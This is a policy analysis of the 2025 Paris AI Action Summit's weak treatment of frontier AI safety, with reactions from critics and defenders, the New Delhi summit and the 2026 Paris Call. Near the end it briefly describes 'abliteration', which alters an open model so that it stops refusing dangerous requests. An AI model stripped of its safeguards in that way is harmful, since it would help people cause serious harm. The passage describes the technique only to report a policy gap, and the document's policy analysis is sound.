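The newsletter was mainly about a poll CeSIA commissioned from OpinionWay. Only 8% of French respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. Three quarters feared losing control of some AI systems. CeSIA used these figures to argue that Macron was out of step with voters. The figures may support that argument, but they don't show whether the summit improved coordination.

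### What the Paris statement contains on safety

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six numbered paragraphs and uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" twice, both times at the end of a list of qualities AI should have. The signatories did not explain what would make a model safe or who would check.

The summit's final statement addressed safety directly only in its fifth paragraph. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. The statement did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, the AI safety institutes, or the risk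 thresholds that ministers had agreed in Seoul to work on.

The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit, so it was the obvious place to review them. In their statement, the leaders did not list the companies that had published a framework, comment on the frameworks' quality or set a date for a review. Individual companies may have met the deadline, but readers cannot tell from the statement. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* goes further and claims that the summit ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". That is slightly unfair, since the signatories did "note" the promises, though doing so committed nobody to anything.

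The leaders also left the International AI Safety Report out of their text. Ali Knott pointed out the omission in *Paris AI Summit summary*, slides from Victoria University of Wellington, and found nothing concrete on AI risks either. The leaders did reaffirm plans for a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN global dialogue on AI governance. Either could eventually help countries coordinate on risks, but governments had already agreed to both in the UN's Global Digital Compact.

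Plans for follow-up were just as thin. The signatories looked forward to a summit in Kigali, an ethics forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit, but assigned none of them to continue the work on thresholds. Some European officials told CSIS that the summit had produced so few tangible results that they were considering asking for no more summits. They preferred to concentrate on existing processes, including those at the UN.

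The speeches in Paris probably do not explain these gaps. EU delegations already had the text of the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, though negotiators could still have changed it after that.

In a memo presenting the summit, the French Foreign Ministry wrote that AI raised questions ranging from "the most extreme risks" to harms already visible, such as deepfakes and fraud, and called for a resolutely ambitious international response. The final text briefly addresses the visible harms but not the extreme risks, so it falls short of France's own standard as well as CeSIA's.

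The Future Society reportedly judged that the summit met 55% of the recommendations from the consultation. The summit could have reached that figure while doing badly on safety, because the recommendations also covered jobs, the environment and public interest AI, where the hosts did launch concrete projects. The experts' main safety proposals, including the company report card and international auditing standards, are missing from the statement. Auditing appears there only among the projects that the public interest platform might support.

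### How others judged the summit

Several people with no formal role in CeSIA's verdict were harsher at the time. Pascale Davies collected reactions for Euronews in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted AI risks to be central to the next one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the declaration was weak and failed to address security threats. He blamed this weakness for some countries' refusal to sign. His institute had urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS.

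Tegmark's explanation partly fits the United Kingdom, which cited national security, but it does not fit the United States. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", as quoted in thezvi's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. A stronger safety section might have won over the United Kingdom, but it would hardly have persuaded the United States.

Policy analysts thought the summit had deliberately moved away from safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the meeting should have continued Bletchley's work on frontier AI but turned to "boosterism". Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, agreed that France wanted to shift the focus from safety to AI's opportunities. But he warned that safety was not necessarily finished as a political issue, because the consensus on AI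 had changed every year since 2022 and sweeping shifts rarely last. He was right about France, which returned to safety within two years.

Some critics were disappointed for reasons other than frontier risk. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the declaration did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms", and he wanted more on unequal access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique thought seeking agreement among so many countries had produced platitudes. She said the signatories "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights, but she was more hopeful about the planned observatory on AI's energy use.

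Leslie and Galissaire worry about present harms, but they were not pleased with the summit. Their comments suggest that France did not trade work on future dangers for firm commitments on present ones.

### The case for the French approach

Anne Bouverot gave the organisers' account to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She said that the aim after Bletchley had been to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education, and that there was also a clear economic goal, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She expected the final declaration to reflect a consensus on inclusive development, and announced a foundation for public interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI.

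Bouverot also argued that people fear AI less once they understand it, try it and see that it is a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks, not science fiction. When a deputy asked what concrete result she hoped for, she replied that the summit's purpose was too broad to reduce to one point. The organisers wanted momentum in every field, through concrete actions where possible and otherwise through greater consensus.

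That account is a reasonable explanation of why the agenda grew, but not of why severe risks dropped out. The Seoul commitments applied to named companies, required a document and set a deadline, which made them about as concrete as anything the organisers had to work with. Bouverot did not mention them in her opening remarks to the deputies.

A blunter defence is that the earlier summits were too narrow. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* says Seoul concentrated on safety to the exclusion of almost everything else, and welcomes the fact that Paris "largely ignored these far-fetched risks". It even regrets that the United States and United Kingdom did not sign, because their signatures would have helped marginalise such risks further. This argument concedes CeSIA's point that the summit sidelined these risks, but disputes that they deserved a place.

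Later events have weakened the claim that the risks are far-fetched, at least for cyberattacks. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's cyber capabilities. CeSIA noted that the model, in work with Mozilla, had found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. That work was defensive, but an attacker could use the same ability to find vulnerabilities to exploit.

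Paris did bring in people and subjects that the first summits had neglected. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), which helped coordinate participation, brought 50 "AI for good" projects to the Grand Palais and held discussions on AI in Africa. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Angela Müller and Spielkamp wrote for AlgorithmWatch that the sustainability of AI itself had become a subject of international politics and would stay one. The French AI association Hub France IA was even more positive in *Quelle énergie à l'AI Action Summit !* (2025), crediting the open format with giving researchers, start-ups and large companies real visibility.

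These are real gains, and a summit limited to frontier AI would probably not have produced them. But the summit could have achieved them and still addressed severe risks. A few sentences on thresholds would not have weakened the energy observatory, and the public consultation before the summit had produced a popular proposal to keep AI under human control.

Defenders can also point to the security work under the "trust in AI" theme. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, ran a crisis exercise on 11 February with 250 specialists in AI and cybersecurity (ANSSI, *AI & Cyber*, 2025). ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* records their answers to guiding questions on how to respond to threats against AI systems. The day after the summit, ANSSI also reported that it had presented months of joint work with French and foreign partners (*Sommet pour l’action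 sur l’intelligence artificielle*, 2025).

The summit did include some practical international cooperation on security. But the exercise was about defending AI systems from attackers, whereas frontier-risk safety is mostly about protecting people from what a powerful model might do or help someone do. The two overlap when, for example, a thief steals a dangerous model, but such an exercise doesn't settle how much dangerous capability a developer should be allowed to release.

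Other safety work took place outside the negotiations. CSIS noted that some side events dealt with loss of control, and CeSIA's own event on the safety institutes had official status. In The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A at Paris AI Summit Speed v Risk*, one attendee said that ways of reporting AI incidents had made some progress at the summit. This is evidence against the claim that the summit had no safety discussion, but weaker evidence against CeSIA's criticism, which was about coordination between governments.

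There is also a historical argument for starting with a technology's benefits. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Touzet (2025) cite the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear energy, where governments met to share technical knowledge for civilian use. The conference drew attention to nuclear safety and led to a lasting international forum during the Cold War. Campos, whose organisation SaferAI shares many of CeSIA's concerns, offered it as a model for restoring cooperation after Paris. The example could also be used to defend the French format, but only if the Paris summit had led to a similar forum for frontier AI, which its statement did not set up.

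### New Delhi and the 2026 Paris Call

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was no improvement by CeSIA's standard. Delegations from more than 80 countries adopted a declaration built around seven guiding pillars, or "chakras", one of which was safe and trustworthy AI. CeSIA counted 15 uses of "voluntary" in the text, more than any other word except "AI". It contrasted this with recent remarks by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all supported some form of global oversight or shared standards.

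CeSIA partly blamed the Trump administration, which had said it "totally" rejected global governance of AI, but argued that other countries could go ahead without the United States. This also applies to Paris, where the countries that signed could have agreed to something stronger among themselves despite American opposition.

France was already changing its position by then. Its G7 presidency had announced that it would work toward a global consensus on AI safety. But on 21 September 2026, when leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

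Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The same text appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and, in full, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is far more specific about frontier AI than the 2025 statement:

| | Paris statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
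|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named | None | Cyber misuse; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control |
| Seoul commitments | "Noted" | Cited as groundwork for further action |
| Testing of models | No commitment | Common evaluation framework; independent testing "where appropriate" |
| Serious incidents | No commitment | Information sharing, reporting and early warning |
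| Shutting down models | No commitment | Developers to build mechanisms for models within their control |
| Shared risk limits | None | None |
| Deadlines or penalties | None | None |

The last two rows help explain CeSIA's reaction. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported CeSIA's view that the call lacks teeth and noted that there are no shared risk limits. The Paris Call has neither the red lines nor the verification body that CeSIA wants.

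The text's firmer parts include a commitment by signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This could matter in countries with strong rules, but there may be little to comply with elsewhere. Developers also promised to be able to halt a model during training and internal use, before the public sees it.

The limit to models "within their control" matters especially for France, which has long favoured open models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot switch off their copies. Users can also remove its safeguards, for instance through "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. In the Paris Call, developers acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it, but did not promise a specific remedy.

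France's return to safety shows that it could host an agreement naming severe risks and get leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, to sign it. Hugging Face is the only AI company in the copy of the 2025 statement that lists organisations as well as states. The United Kingdom, which refused to sign in 2025, is also on the Government of the Netherlands' list of nine states and nine companies for the later agreement. Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies, and did not include the United Kingdom.

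It does not prove that France could have obtained the same text in February 2025. Models had become much more capable in the meantime, and the UN Security Council had held a meeting on AI in September 2026. There is also no evidence that CeSIA's criticism changed Macron's mind.

The more specific Paris Call also attracted far fewer governments than the 2025 statement, which 58 countries backed. China backed the statement but did not sign the Paris Call. The United States signed neither, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November discussions. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call either, so even its voluntary promises do not cover some of the largest AI developers.
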